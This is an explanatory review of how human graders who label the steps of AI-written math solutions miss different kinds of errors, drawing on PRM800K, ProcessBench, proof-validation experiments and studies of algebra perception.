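# Which kinds of reasoning errors human step graders miss most often

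## What step graders do and how their mistakes are counted

A step grader is a person who reads a worked solution, usually to a mathematics problem, and marks each step as correct or incorrect. The solutions mostly come from language models. AI developers use the marks to train process reward models, which score reasoning one step at a time. Researchers also use the marks as an answer key to test how well these models find mistakes. If a grader overlooks an error, the wrong step enters the data labeled "correct", and models trained on the data learn from that label. How often graders overlook an error appears to depend a good deal on the kind of error.

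The main alternative, outcome supervision, needs only the final answer of each solution, which a program can usually check. But it doesn't show where a solution went wrong, and it gives full credit to bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. Step labels address both problems, though people must spend many hours reading solutions to produce them.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to mark the first step with a major mistake in solutions to grade-school problems. The researchers labelled every earlier step correct, and that step and everything after it incorrect, which gave them 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) released PRM800K, the OpenAI dataset that made human step labels well known, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It has roughly eighty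 times as many labels, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Some recent datasets don't use human graders. *LeanPRM* (2026), for example, relies on the proof-checking software Lean and has 152,005 step labels.

### How PRM800K collected its labels

The problems in PRM800K come from MATH, a collection of competition problems. A language model wrote the solutions, one step per line, and graders labeled each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in its context and easy to verify. A positive step meets those criteria and also moves the solution forward. Every other step is negative.

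A negative label therefore covers more than errors. In the second phase of the work, OpenAI told graders to reject any step they could check only with pencil and paper, since a good solution would have explained it better, and any step that led into an obvious dead end. A grader who marks a true but unexplained step negative has followed the rules, so it would be unfair to count that mark as a false alarm.

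Phase 1 of PRM800K produced about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the dataset. Graders rated several candidate versions of each next step and could write their own if every candidate was bad. Many candidates were near-copies, and graders spent a lot of time on long, dull solutions. For phase 2, OpenAI generated whole solutions in advance and ended the task at the first negative step. It ran this phase in ten rounds, retraining its reward model between rounds, and chose solutions that reached a wrong final answer but that the current reward model rated highly. In phase 2, 13.2% of solutions ended correctly, against 85.1% in phase 1, although 74.1% of phase 2 steps were correct. PRM800K therefore contains a larger share of errors that a reward model missed than a random sample of language model errors would, and these aren't necessarily the errors that people miss.

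One record in the released data concerns the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The solution opens with two lines of planning, which the grader marked neutral. The third line wrongly gives 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is 320,000, and the grader marked it negative. The steps after it have no labels. Most of them are sound, but the solution reuses the wrong factorisation near the end and arrives at 320,000 instead of 40,000.

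To screen graders for phase 2, OpenAI's researchers prepared quality-control questions by marking which steps a grader could reasonably call incorrect. Each candidate labelled 30 of these questions, and only those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time could continue. In each later round, OpenAI mixed 10 to 20 more such questions into the ordinary work, removed graders whose quality slipped too far, and wrote teaching material on common mistakes. The 75% pass mark is fairly lenient, and it measures agreement with the researchers' marks, not the share of errors a grader catches.

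Graders saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because OpenAI did not want to bias them towards one way of solving the problem. After grading a few dozen phase 2 solutions, a grader had good reason to expect an error somewhere in the next one, an expectation that other people reading a proof may not have.

### Kinds of error

The errors that graders have to find differ in what it takes to see them.

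| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | The method is right but the calculation gives a wrong number | 7 × 18 = 116 |
| Sign error | A plus, a minus or the direction of an inequality is wrong after a manipulation | From −2x < 6 to x < −3 |
| Case error | An argument that splits into cases omits or mishandles one | Dividing by x without treating x = 0 |
| Invalid inference | The conclusion does not follow from what it is drawn from, even if it is true | n² is divisible by 4, so n is divisible by 4 |
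| Circular argument | The argument assumes what it sets out to prove | Showing that a series converges by a rule that holds only for convergent series |
| False lemma | A stepping stone in the argument is a false general statement | Every continuous function has a derivative |

A grader can find an arithmetic slip by redoing one calculation, and a sign error by comparing a line with the one before it. A false lemma is also confined to one line, but the grader needs knowledge or a counterexample to recognise it. In an invalid inference, both lines may be true. The error is in the warrant, the often unstated reason for moving from one line to the other.

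Case errors and circular arguments may not be visible in any single step. OpenAI's phase 2 instructions included a solution to x² + x = 0 that rewrites the equation as x(x + 1) = 0, notes that if x is not 0 then x + 1 = 0, and answers x = −1. The first two steps are correct. Leaving out x = 0 becomes an error only when the solution ends without it, so OpenAI wanted the negative label on the final answer. To give that label, a grader has to remember at the end that the solution has not covered x = 0.

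Step-label datasets seldom sort errors in this way. For *ProcessBench*, a test set of 3,400 solutions from Alibaba's Qwen team, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave annotators four rough error categories (mathematical, logical, conceptual and completeness). They did not ask annotators to record which applied, because the researchers considered the sorting intractable. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which deals with physics solutions, asked for a category in its pilot but dropped the question because agreement was too low. Even if graders recorded a category for every error they found, the record would leave out the errors they missed.

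### Misses and false alarms

Two rates describe a grader's mistakes. The detection rate, H, is the share of real errors that the grader marks as errors, and the miss rate is 1 − H. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of correct steps that the grader marks as wrong. Neither rate is much use alone. For example, a grader who marks every step as wrong has a miss rate of zero but a false alarm rate of 1.

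Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists use to study how people and instruments tell signals from noise, combines H and F into two other quantities. In this setting, one can picture each step as raising some amount of suspicion in the rater. The amount varies from step to step along a bell curve, and the curve for wrong steps sits higher than the curve for correct ones. The rater objects whenever suspicion passes a certain threshold. If the two curves have the same width, then

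d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and smaller proportions give negative values. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two curves, or how well the rater tells wrong steps from correct ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A positive c means that the rater tends to let doubtful steps pass.

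Suppose one rater catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of correct steps. Since z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.10) is −1.282, d' is about 1.81 and c about 0.38. A second rater catches 50% of errors and wrongly rejects 4% of correct steps, so d' is about 1.75 and c about 0.88. The two are almost equally good at telling errors from correct steps. The second misses more errors, 50% against 30%, mainly because that rater is more reluctant to reject a step. With the first rater's criterion, the second would catch about 69% of errors and wrongly reject about 10.5% of correct steps.

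The remedy for missed errors depends on whether the rater has low sensitivity or a high criterion. A rater with low sensitivity probably needs more knowledge or more time. Different instructions may lower a high criterion, which can also shift with circumstances such as how rare errors are. An experiment needs correct steps as well as wrong ones to separate the two causes. If people read only faulty proofs, researchers can calculate a miss rate but can't tell whether the readers had trouble distinguishing wrong steps from correct ones or were reluctant to mark steps wrong.

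Both rates also depend on what counts as a wrong step. The last line of the greatest-common-factor solution multiplies 512 by 625 correctly, but the 512 comes from the earlier slip. *Hard2Verify* (2025) required its annotators to mark such a step incorrect, even if its own logic was sound. Zheng and colleagues asked only for the earliest error, because they considered the status of later steps debatable. Under the *Hard2Verify* rule, one early slip can add many wrong steps to the total, and a grader who catches it may get credit for all of them. Severity also complicates the count. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate fatal errors from recoverable ones, such as minor algebraic mistakes and local sign-convention issues.

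### Why agreement is not detection

Step-label datasets mostly publish agreement, meaning how often two graders reach the same verdict. Agreement is convenient to measure because it needs no answer key, but without one it can't reveal an error that every grader missed. If two graders check 100 steps, 10 of which contain errors, and both flag only the same four errors, they agree on all 100 steps. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is a perfect 1, even though each grader missed 60% of the errors.

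Disagreement between graders is more informative, particularly disagreement about where an error lies. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) had mathematics PhDs and comparably qualified researchers judge language models' answers to university textbook exercises, with a reference solution available. One annotator judged 600 answers, and a second independently judged 180 of them. The two agreed on whether to accept an answer in 89.4% of cases (kappa 0.771). When both rejected an answer, they named the same first error step only 52.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 43.2% to 62.1%), and steps within one step of each other 76.9% of the time.

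If two graders name different first errors, either the one who chose the earlier step rejected a correct step or the other accepted a wrong one, unless they disagree about which faults are serious enough to count. Some disagreements of only one step may also be harmless, because a fault can span two adjacent steps. That does not explain the remaining 23% or so, where the graders were at least two steps apart.

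The pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* found a similar gap, though it covered only 18 solutions. Agreement was 0.859 on whether a solution contained an error, 0.434 on the exact step and 0.643 when steps could differ by one. A study that counts a detection whenever a rater rejects a faulty solution may therefore report a much higher detection rate than one that also requires the rater to identify the right step.

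The textbook study also gives a false-acceptance rate of 8.7% and a false-rejection rate of 18.1% for an AI model, gpt-5.6-luna, not for human graders. The model reviewed each answer eight times and accepted it only if no review found a substantive error. The 8.7% is the share of the model's accepted answers that humans rejected, whereas a miss rate is the share of all faulty answers that were accepted. The totals that Fang and colleagues publish imply a miss rate of roughly 7% and a false alarm rate of roughly 22% for the model, if the human verdicts are correct.

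### How researchers establish which steps are wrong

To measure a grader's miss rate, researchers need a way to know the right label without relying on that grader. They can have labels adjudicated later, collect solutions whose final answer is wrong, or plant errors themselves.

Adjudication takes a lot of time. *Hard2Verify* put every solution through one round of grading and three of review, and a solution took 90 minutes to grade on average. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) had two experts independently grade more than 40% of its solutions and settle their differences by discussion. Fang and colleagues sent a case to a third annotator if the first two disagreed on the verdict, if either found it unjudgeable, or if confidence was low. An error that the first two had both confidently missed would never reach the third. Miss rates based on adjudicated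 labels are therefore probably too low. These labels can also count a correct objection as a false alarm if only one unusually sharp grader sees the error.

A wrong final answer proves that at least one step is wrong, provided the answer key is right, but a solution can contain a faulty step and still reach the correct answer. Among solutions with correct final answers, experts working for Zheng and colleagues found a faulty step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and 51.8% of those for problems from Omni-MATH, an Olympiad-level collection.

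These experts had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had passed an examination for the job. Three of them read each solution, and if they disagreed about the first error, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three agreed. The researchers discarded the solutions on which no three experts agreed, about 30% of the total. They also discarded every solution that had a wrong final answer but in which the experts had found no error. Unless the answer key was wrong, the experts missed an error in each of these. Zheng and colleagues put such cases at under 1%, mostly among the Olympiad-level problems, and give no exact count.

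An individual expert may miss more than 1% of errors, because the figure counts a miss only when at least three experts passed the solution. It leaves out experts who missed an error but were outvoted, and those who overlooked the first error but objected to a later step. The experts also had the reference answers and solutions, so they could tell when something had to be wrong. Most of the contested solutions, where individual misses were most likely, were among the 30% discarded. Among the Omni-MATH solutions that were kept, the first three experts had agreed immediately on only 47.8% of the faulty ones, compared with 80.1% of the sound ones.

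Planting errors avoids most of these problems. Researchers change a step in a sound solution, so they know which step is wrong and how. They can then show the same raters an arithmetic slip and a circular argument and compare detection rates directly, which neither adjudication nor a wrong final answer allows. Planted errors are somewhat less realistic, because they may clash with the lines around them, whereas a language model that makes a mistake will often write the rest of the solution to fit it.

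## Experiments that compare several kinds of error

Kinds of error are hard to compare across separate studies because the readers, the mathematics and the instructions usually differ too. Experiments in which the same people judge several kinds of error in similar material give better evidence. The main ones come from research on mathematics teaching. Their raters were students and university mathematicians who gave one verdict on a whole proof, not paid step graders who mark single lines.

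### Four purported proofs of one theorem

Sommerhoff and Ufer (2019), in *Acceptance criteria for validating mathematical proofs used by school students*, showed three groups of people the same four purported proofs of a theorem from elementary number theory. One proof was sound, and each of the others had a different planted error.

The first group was 114 school leavers who had signed up for a voluntary course before starting a mathematics degree. The second was 66 university mathematics students, at the end of their first or third semester, on a voluntary course about proving. The third was 273 mathematicians at German universities, including 170 doctoral students and 31 professors. The researchers told the students that fellow students had written the proofs, and told the mathematicians that first-semester students had. Everyone had to say whether each text was a "correct mathematical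 proof" and then give a reason.

One faulty proof was a proof by examples, which checks the theorem for some numbers and concludes that it holds for all of them. Researchers call this inductive reasoning, but unlike mathematical induction, it is not a valid method of proof. The second was a circular argument, and the third had a wrong warrant.

*Proof validation aspects and cognitive student prerequisites in undergraduate mathematics* (Sommerhoff, Ufer and Kollar, 2016) contains what is probably the same wrong-warrant proof. Its supposed author, Martin, has to show that 3 divides a³ + 3a² + 2a for every whole number a. He adds the coefficients, 1 + 3 + 2 = 6, notes that 3 divides 6, and concludes that 3 divides the whole expression.

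Martin's conclusion is true, because the expression equals a(a + 1)(a + 2) and one of any three consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 3. But the unstated general rule he relies on is false. The coefficients of a² + 2a add up to 3, yet a² + 2a equals 8 when a = 2, and 8 is not a multiple of 3. Adding the coefficients gives an expression's value only at a = 1, so Martin has in effect checked one case. His rule also resembles a correct one that most people learn at school, that a number is divisible by 3 if the sum of its digits is, which may make readers more likely to miss the error.

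The table gives the share of each group that reached the right verdict.

| Purported proof | School leavers | University students | Mathematicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound proof (accepted) | 82.5% | 81.8% | 97.8% |
| Proof by examples (rejected) | 86.0% | 84.8% | 97.8% |
| Wrong warrant (rejected) | 57.0% | 47.0% | 88.3% |
| Circular argument (rejected) | 42.1% | 24.2% | 95.2% |

Both student groups did well on the proof by examples and much worse on the other two errors. Within each group, the differences between the four proofs were statistically significant. The students did worse than chance on the circular argument, so they can't simply have been guessing. Most of them seem to have found the proof convincing.

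Of the 66 university students, 16 rejected the circular argument and 12 failed to accept the sound proof, so they objected to a circular argument only slightly more often than to a correct one. If every failure to accept the sound proof counts as a false alarm, the students' sensitivity, d', is about 0.2 for the circular argument, 0.8 for the wrong warrant and 1.9 for the proof by examples. These values are rough, since they rest on a single proof of each kind. Still, a general reluctance to object can't explain the differences between them, because the same students readily rejected the proof by examples.

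School leavers appear to have done better than university students on the circular argument, but this is weak evidence of a real difference between them. The two groups did not differ significantly across all four proofs, and both consisted of volunteers for particular courses.

The order of difficulty was different among the mathematicians. They had the most trouble with the wrong warrant, although only 2.9% called that proof correct, compared with 3.3% for the circular argument and 1.5% for the proof by examples. Another 7.3% answered "don't know" for the wrong warrant, against about 1% for each of the other two errors. Some who did not give the expected verdicts commented that the proof could easily be corrected. The miss rate for the wrong warrant depends on how the undecided mathematicians would answer if they had to choose. It could be as low as 3% or as high as about 10%, or nearly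 12% if the few who gave no answer would also have accepted the proof.

The mathematicians are probably the closest match to the doctoral-level annotators behind datasets such as *ProcessBench*. However, a short proof in elementary number theory is far easier than mathematicians' usual work, and annotators often read Olympiad or university problems that are hard even for them. The mathematicians' detection rates are therefore likely to be higher than those of comparable annotators on harder material. The student results may be more relevant to graders with little training in proofs, though paid graders, unlike these students, go through screening and receive instructions.

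### Whether readers gave the right reason

Sommerhoff and Ufer compared each written reason for rejecting a faulty proof with the error they had planted, to see whether the person had noticed that error. A researcher and a student assistant coded the reasons. On the fifth of the data that both coded, they agreed almost perfectly about which reasons matched (kappa of at least 0.93).

In the next table, the first figure is the share of the whole group that gave a matching reason, and the figure in brackets is the share among those who gave any reason.

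| Planted error | School leavers | University students | Mathematicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof by examples | 64.0% (80.2%) | 62.1% (82.0%) | 74.0% (88.2%) |
| Wrong warrant | 50.9% (72.5%) | 30.3% (44.4%) | 83.5% (97.0%) |
| Circular argument | 19.3% (41.5%) | 9.1% (31.6%) | 76.6% (89.3%) |

Only six of the 66 university students identified the circularity. Another 13 gave an unrelated reason, and the rest gave none. Thirty-one university students rejected the proof with the wrong warrant, and 20 gave a reason that matched the error.

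Both measures only approximate a detection rate. Counting verdicts includes people who rejected the proof for a bad reason, while counting reasons leaves out people who saw the error but didn't write it down. The second problem is obvious among the mathematicians. Almost all of them rejected the proof by examples, but their share of matching reasons is lowest for that proof. About one in six gave no reason for rejecting it, and some of the others only commented on the task or the notation.

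The stricter measure is arguably more relevant to step grading, because a grader who rejects a circular proof over a harmless detail in its second line will put the negative label on the wrong step. By that measure, the university students' detection rate for the circular argument was closer to 9% than to 24%.

### A second theorem and the students' other abilities

The 2016 paper more directly addresses the same question of which errors students find easy or hard to detect. It seems to report on the same university students, so it isn't independent evidence. Both papers describe a group of 66, with 24 men, 41 women and one person who gave no answer, and their counts of correct verdicts on the three faulty proofs differ by only one student. In the 2016 paper, 86.4% of students rejected the proof by examples, 45.5% rejected the proof with the wrong warrant, and 22.7% rejected the proof with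 an error in its overall structure, which corresponds to the circular argument.

Two days after the first test, Sommerhoff and colleagues gave the students another theorem with four new purported proofs, again one sound and three with the same kinds of error. The same pattern appeared. The first result is therefore less likely to have come from a peculiarity of one badly written proof, although the two tests together included only two proofs of each kind. The researchers wanted the test repeated in other areas of mathematics.

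They also fitted a statistical model to the first set of verdicts to compare the kinds of error while allowing for differences between students. The model's coefficients imply that the odds of a right verdict were about 18 times lower for the proof with the structural error than for the sound proof, and between four and five times lower for the proof with the wrong warrant. The proof by examples was about as easy to judge as the sound proof.

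Some students marked a faulty proof as correct even though their own explanation showed that they had spotted its weakness, perhaps because they thought that a similar argument would work. When the researchers counted these answers as successes, the rates changed only slightly and the order of the errors stayed the same, so most of the misses were real failures to notice. Some mathematicians in the later study were similarly lenient with proofs that were easy to repair. Clear instructions could presumably prevent these misses by telling graders to mark a step as wrong even if it can be repaired.

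The students also took six tests of their knowledge and abilities, and only two were significantly related to how well they judged proofs: conceptual knowledge of mathematics and metacognitive awareness, which is roughly the habit of monitoring one's own thinking. The two relations were similar in strength, and conceptual knowledge helped most with the structural error. Neither skill at routine procedures nor skill at solving problems showed a significant relation, though 66 students are too few to rule out a modest effect. If this holds for graders, an entrance test that asks candidates to solve problems may not select those who are best at finding errors.

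### Three errors in an engineering solution

The proofs in these experiments were short texts that researchers had written for the purpose. In *VArsity*, Talkington and Molzahn (2025) describe students who looked for errors in a long solution from a language model, which is closer to what step graders usually check. The 30 students were taking a power systems course at Georgia Tech, and most were in their final undergraduate year or first graduate year. As part of their assessment, they had to identify all the errors in a solution by ChatGPT o1, explain them and supply a correct solution.

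The problem concerns reactive power, which moves back and forth between a source and a load without doing useful work. The load's demand varies from −36 to 60 units. The task is to choose an inductor that always stays connected, and a capacitor that a switch can add, so that the source has to handle as little reactive power as possible in the worst case. The solution contains three errors:

- It chooses the components so that the source's reactive power is zero at the two ends of the range. The worst case is then 48 units, in the middle. Moving the two zero points inwards, to −12 and 36, would reduce the worst case to 24.
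- It gives the source's reactive power at the extremes as up to 60 or 96 units, although under its own switching rule the figure never exceeds 48.
- It asserts that one cannot do better with a single fixed capacitor and a single fixed inductor. Talkington and Molzahn call this meaningless, because the capacitor is switched.

The first error is a bad strategic choice, and most of the calculations that follow from it are correct. The second is a wrong number, which a reader can catch by comparing it with others in the solution. The third is a general claim made without any supporting argument.

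Eleven students found all three errors, five found two, seven found one and seven found none. Together they made 50 of the 90 possible detections (56%) and missed the other 44%, although they knew there were errors to find.

Talkington and Molzahn do not report which errors the students missed. The counts show only that at least 11 and at most 23 of the 30 students found each error, a detection rate between 37% and 77%. One error may have been much harder to detect than the others, or all three may have been about equally hard.

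One student's experience suggests how a careful reader could miss the strategic error. The student first solved the problem without looking at ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer and then did not know how to proceed. Checking independently does not help if the grader makes the same mistake as the model. OpenAI's graders for PRM800K at least had the correct final answer, so they could see when a solution reached a wrong one.

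An earlier class did much better with an earlier model. In 2023 the instructors used a similar problem and a GPT-4 solution with nearly a dozen significant errors, and 21 of 28 students found all or nearly all of them. Many of the errors were blatant. One value was wrong by three orders of magnitude, and the solution subtracted the values of two components directly, which is incorrect because they were connected in parallel. The comparison is limited because the students, the problem and the standard for success all differed. Still, the result is what one would expect if better models make fewer errors and the remaining ones are harder to see.

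### Agreement on the kind of error

Other projects have asked people to classify the errors in AI solutions, but they report how much graders agree rather than how often they catch errors. The most detailed figures come from *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote in their own fields. Each problem's author grades the models' solutions and marks which of four kinds of mistake each one contains. To test the reliability of these marks, several people independently graded solutions to 43 of the problems, which gave 144 pairs of judgments to compare.

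| Mark on the whole solution | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Correct final result | 93.7% |
| Invented facts or references | 74.4% |
| Conceptual error | 74.0% |
| Calculation error | 70.4% |
| Incorrect logic | 66.7% |

The ranking in the table is weak evidence that errors of logic are the hardest to recognise, or of which errors graders miss in general, because raw agreement also depends on how common an error is. If two graders each give a mark at random to 40% of solutions, they will agree 52% of the time. If each gives it to only 15%, they will agree about 75% of the time, mostly because neither gives the mark. Logical errors were by far the most common kind in *IMProofBench*, appearing in 40% of the solutions by one model, Claude Opus 4.6, while the other kinds stayed well below 20%. If the regraded solutions had a similar mix, 67% agreement on logic would be better than chance, and 70% agreement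 on calculation might not be.

Two graders may also see the same flaw and classify it differently. Schmitt and colleagues describe a solution in which Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly calculated a quantity for three cases and claimed that the results implied a quadratic formula. The true formula is more complicated, and some quadratic will fit any three values. This is a research-level proof by examples, the error that students in the German study reliably rejected. A grader could reasonably classify it as incorrect logic, a conceptual error or both.

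In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), three people with long experience of grading graduate mathematics judged language models' answers to 11 graph theory proof problems. They had a reference solution and did not know which model had written each answer. Kappa between pairs of evaluators on whether an answer was correct ranged from 0.48 to 0.83. When the models were told to reason step by step, kappa fell from 0.77 to 0.48 for one pair and rose from 0.69 to 0.83 for another. The evaluators also classified each failed answer by type of error, such as an invented definition, a correct method carried out wrongly, or incomplete reasoning. Nader and colleagues do not give a measure of agreement on these types, but they note that for most topics at least two evaluators independently reported the same one.

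*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) describes an older dataset, made when language models were weaker. Annotators without special expertise looked for the first mistake in solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, to four types of task. At least three people read each solution, and the majority label was used. The annotators agreed almost perfectly. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for full agreement, ranged from 0.979 to 0.998 across the four tasks and was 0.984 for multistep arithmetic and 0.996 for logical deduction.

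These figures are for types of task, not kinds of error, and Tyen and colleagues chose the tasks so that mistakes would be unambiguous. In one example, a solution that sorts four words alphabetically leaves one out. The annotators agreed at least as well on logical deduction as on arithmetic, which suggests that logic itself isn't the obstacle. People can check a deduction as mechanically as a sum when every step follows a simple rule, but proofs are harder to check because the reader often has to supply the rule.

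Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, listed nine types of error in step-by-step reasoning, including arithmetic errors, missing steps, contradictions between steps and needless repetition. They also planted errors in correct solutions, but to test automatic scores, not human graders.

None of these projects measures how often paid graders miss each kind of error in AI solutions. The student experiments do measure how often readers miss each kind, but they used different readers and shorter texts.

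### What majority voting does to the gap

Dataset builders often hope to make up for individual mistakes by having several people label the same solution and taking the majority verdict. Whether this helps depends on how hard the error is to see. Suppose that each of three raters catches an error with probability p, independently of the others. The majority catches it if exactly two of them do, or all three, so the probability is

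3p²(1 − p) + p³

This is higher than p when p is above one half, and lower when p is below one half. Voting amplifies whatever most raters tend to do, including missing an error. The next table applies the formula to the rates that Sommerhoff and Ufer found. Its last column gives the probability of rejection if one objection is enough to reject a proof, which is 1 − (1 − p)³.

| Purported proof and raters | One rater rejects | Majority of three rejects | At least one of three rejects |
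|---|---|---|---|
| Circular argument, university students | 24.2% | 14.7% | 56.4% |
| Wrong warrant, university students | 47.0% | 45.5% | 85.1% |
| Wrong warrant, school leavers | 57.0% | 60.4% | 92.0% |
| Proof by examples, university students | 84.8% | 93.8% | 99.6% |
| Sound proof, university students | 18.2% | 8.7% | 45.3% |

For the university students, majority voting would widen the gap in detection rates between the easiest and hardest errors from about 61 percentage points to 79. It would also halve the false alarm rate, so the labels would look more accurate even though more circular arguments would go undetected. Majority voting would work better for the mathematicians, whose detection rates are all well above one half. A majority of three would catch 96% of wrong warrants and over 99% of the other two errors.

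Rejecting an argument when any one rater objects catches more errors of every kind, but it also rejects many sound proofs. With three university students as raters, this rule would reject 56% of circular arguments and 45% of sound proofs. It can't separate the two much better than that because these students could barely tell them apart. Finding a rater without a particular blind spot helps more than adding raters who share it.

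The formula assumes that graders err independently, which is optimistic if they have read the same training material or share a misconception. If three graders always gave the same verdict, voting would leave detection at 24% for the circular argument and 85% for the proof by examples. The effect of a real vote probably lies between those of full independence and full agreement. It can also vary within one kind of error, because some circular arguments are much easier to spot than others, and a majority will tend to catch the obvious ones and miss the rest.

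## Arithmetic slips and sign errors

Arithmetic slips and sign errors are mistakes in carrying out a sound method, whereas in a conceptual error the method itself is wrong. A grader can tell whether a line contains a slip by redoing that line, without judging the whole argument.

Annotators need a rule for borderline cases. *MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025), a collection of machine-written problems and answers with labeled errors, classifies an error as one of logic if the solution sets up the wrong equation, and as computational if the equation is right but the later calculation fails. Computational errors include mistakes in manipulating symbols, and therefore sign errors. Of the 610 wrong answers in the collection, 232 (38%) had a computational error and 317 (52%) had an error of logic. The answers came from three models that are now old, the smallest with only 1.5 billion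 parameters, and current models probably make fewer slips.

The same wrong sign can come from inattention or from not knowing how to multiply negative numbers, and a step grader can mark the line wrong without knowing which was the cause. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) describes the same problem in spreadsheets, where a typing mistake in a finished formula may look exactly like a mistake in reasoning.

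### Following a wrong sign

Suppose a solution to −2(x − 3) = 10 runs as follows:

1. −2(x − 3) = 10
2. −2x − 6 = 10
3. −2x = 16
4. x = −8

Line 2 should be −2x + 6 = 10, because −2 times −3 is +6, and the right answer is x = −2. Line 3 adds 6 to both sides of line 2, and line 4 divides both sides by −2. Both steps are correct given the line before, though some labeling rules would still count them as wrong. A grader who compares each line only with the previous one can catch the error only at line 2.

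A grader can also find the error by substitution. Putting x = −8 into line 1 gives 22 instead of 10, so the solution contains an error. The same value satisfies lines 2, 3 and 4, so the error is in the step from line 1 to line 2.

A grader can also check an expansion by substituting a number for x. At x = 1, −2(x − 3) equals 4, but −2x − 6 equals −8. Zero is the easiest number to try, but it won't reveal a sign error in the x term. For example, −2(x − 3) and the incorrect expansion 2x + 6 both equal 6 at x = 0.

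### Wrong results that look right

These checks help only if the grader does them, and a grader is more likely to skip them when a line looks right. Psychologists study which false calculations look right by showing people simple sums and products and timing how long they take to judge each one true or false. People tend to reject a false answer more slowly, or accept it more often, when it is close to the true answer, when it is the answer to a related problem (as in 3 + 4 = 12, where 12 is 3 × 4), or when both answers are odd or both are even.

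The slip 7 × 18 = 116 has two of these features, since 116 is fairly close to 126 and both are even. Still, the experiments mostly use facts that adults know by heart, so they are better evidence about first impressions than about how often a grader would miss a slip in a longer calculation.

The layout of an equation can also mislead. For *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, Landy and Goldstone (2007) ran four experiments in which undergraduates judged whether equations were valid, meaning true whatever numbers the letters stand for. In the first, 51 students each judged 240 test equations, half of them invalid. The two sides of an equation always had the same letters, with the same operations in the same order, but the order of the letters could differ. One invalid equation was

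w + n × r + k = r + k × w + n

In the equation w + n × r + k = r + k × w + n, multiplication comes before addition, so the left side means w + (n × r) + k and the right side means r + (k × w) + n. If w, n, r and k are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the left side is 11 and the right side is 9. A reader who wrongly adds first will read the equation as (w + n) × (r + k) = (r + k) × (w + n) and accept it.

Landy and Goldstone varied the spacing between symbols in equations. Some equations had narrow gaps around each plus sign and wide gaps around each multiplication sign, which encourages readers to add before multiplying. In others, the spacing supported the correct order or was neutral. For half of the equations, adding first would change the verdict. The rest had the same verdict either way, so they showed whether odd spacing simply made equations harder to read.

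The analysis covers 44 students, because the researchers excluded seven who scored below 60% on neutrally spaced equations. When the order of operations mattered, the students judged 93.7% of equations correctly with helpful spacing but only about 55% with misleading spacing, which is hardly better than guessing. When the order did not matter, the difference was only 2 percentage points.

Across all conditions, the students rejected 82.2% of invalid equations and 13.6% of valid ones, so they missed 17.8% of the invalid equations. Their d' was about 2.0 and their criterion was close to zero. The small difference in accuracy between valid and invalid equations did not change significantly with the spacing. Misleading spacing therefore seems to have reduced the students' ability to tell valid equations from invalid ones, rather than only making them more willing to accept equations.

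Practice with feedback helped, but spacing still made a difference of 14 points at the end of the experiment, even though the screen had shown a check mark or an X after every answer. Students also knew they should ignore the spacing, and Landy and Goldstone had reminded them of the order of operations beforehand. A similar reminder in a grader's instructions might therefore have a limited effect.

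The later experiments used other ways to suggest a grouping. Ovals drawn around parts of an equation had a strong effect. Terms of similar shape and neighboring letters of the alphabet had smaller but still significant effects.

Step graders probably face a weaker form of the problem. In the first experiment, the widest gaps were about eight times the narrowest, and students were told to work quickly without sacrificing accuracy. Their correct verdicts took 2.3 seconds on average. Many typesetting programs also leave less space around multiplication signs than around plus signs, which helps readers multiply before adding. Graders who see solutions as plain text may not have that help.

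### Algebra rules with a familiar shape

Some false steps in algebra look like a rule the reader knows. In *Visual Salience of Algebraic Transformations*, Kirshner and Awtry (2004) argue that people learn certain rules partly by their shape. In (xy)² = x²y², the letters keep their order and the exponent seems to move onto each of them. The two sides of x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y) are not as obviously connected visually. Students regularly extend the first rule to the false (x + y)² = x² + y², but almost never extend the second to x² + y² = (x + y)(x − y).

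To test the idea, Kirshner and Awtry taught eight rules, only four of which had a strong visual pattern, to 114 seventh-graders who had not yet studied algebra. Two classes learned the rules in ordinary notation, and the other two used tree diagrams, which show the order of operations by branching and remove the visual pattern.

The test included expressions to which none of the rules applied, such as x² + y², where the right choice was "none of these". In ordinary notation, students chose this answer 13.0% of the time when the tempting rule had a strong visual pattern and 19.8% of the time when it did not. With tree diagrams, they chose it more often for the visual rules (15.2%) than for the others (10.9%). When a rule did apply, students using ordinary notation found the right result 73.0% of the time for the visual rules and 40.4% of the time for the others. In ordinary notation, the visual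 pattern helped students use a rule correctly but made it harder to see when the rule did not apply.

The evidence for the second effect is fairly weak. The students did poorly with both sets of rules, and random guessing among the six options would have produced about 17% correct answers. Each rule had only one such question. When the researchers analyzed the results by question, the interaction between type of rule and notation fell just short of statistical significance. These percentages are also not miss rates, because the students had to choose the result of a step, whereas a grader judges a result someone else has written.

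Still, the idea could explain why a grader might accept −2x − 6 in the worked example. One of the rules in the study was 2(x − y) = 2x − 2y, where the minus sign carries over unchanged. The false expansion −2(x − 3) = −2x − 6 has the same shape, and the grader has to notice that the minus sign before the 2 makes the last term +6.

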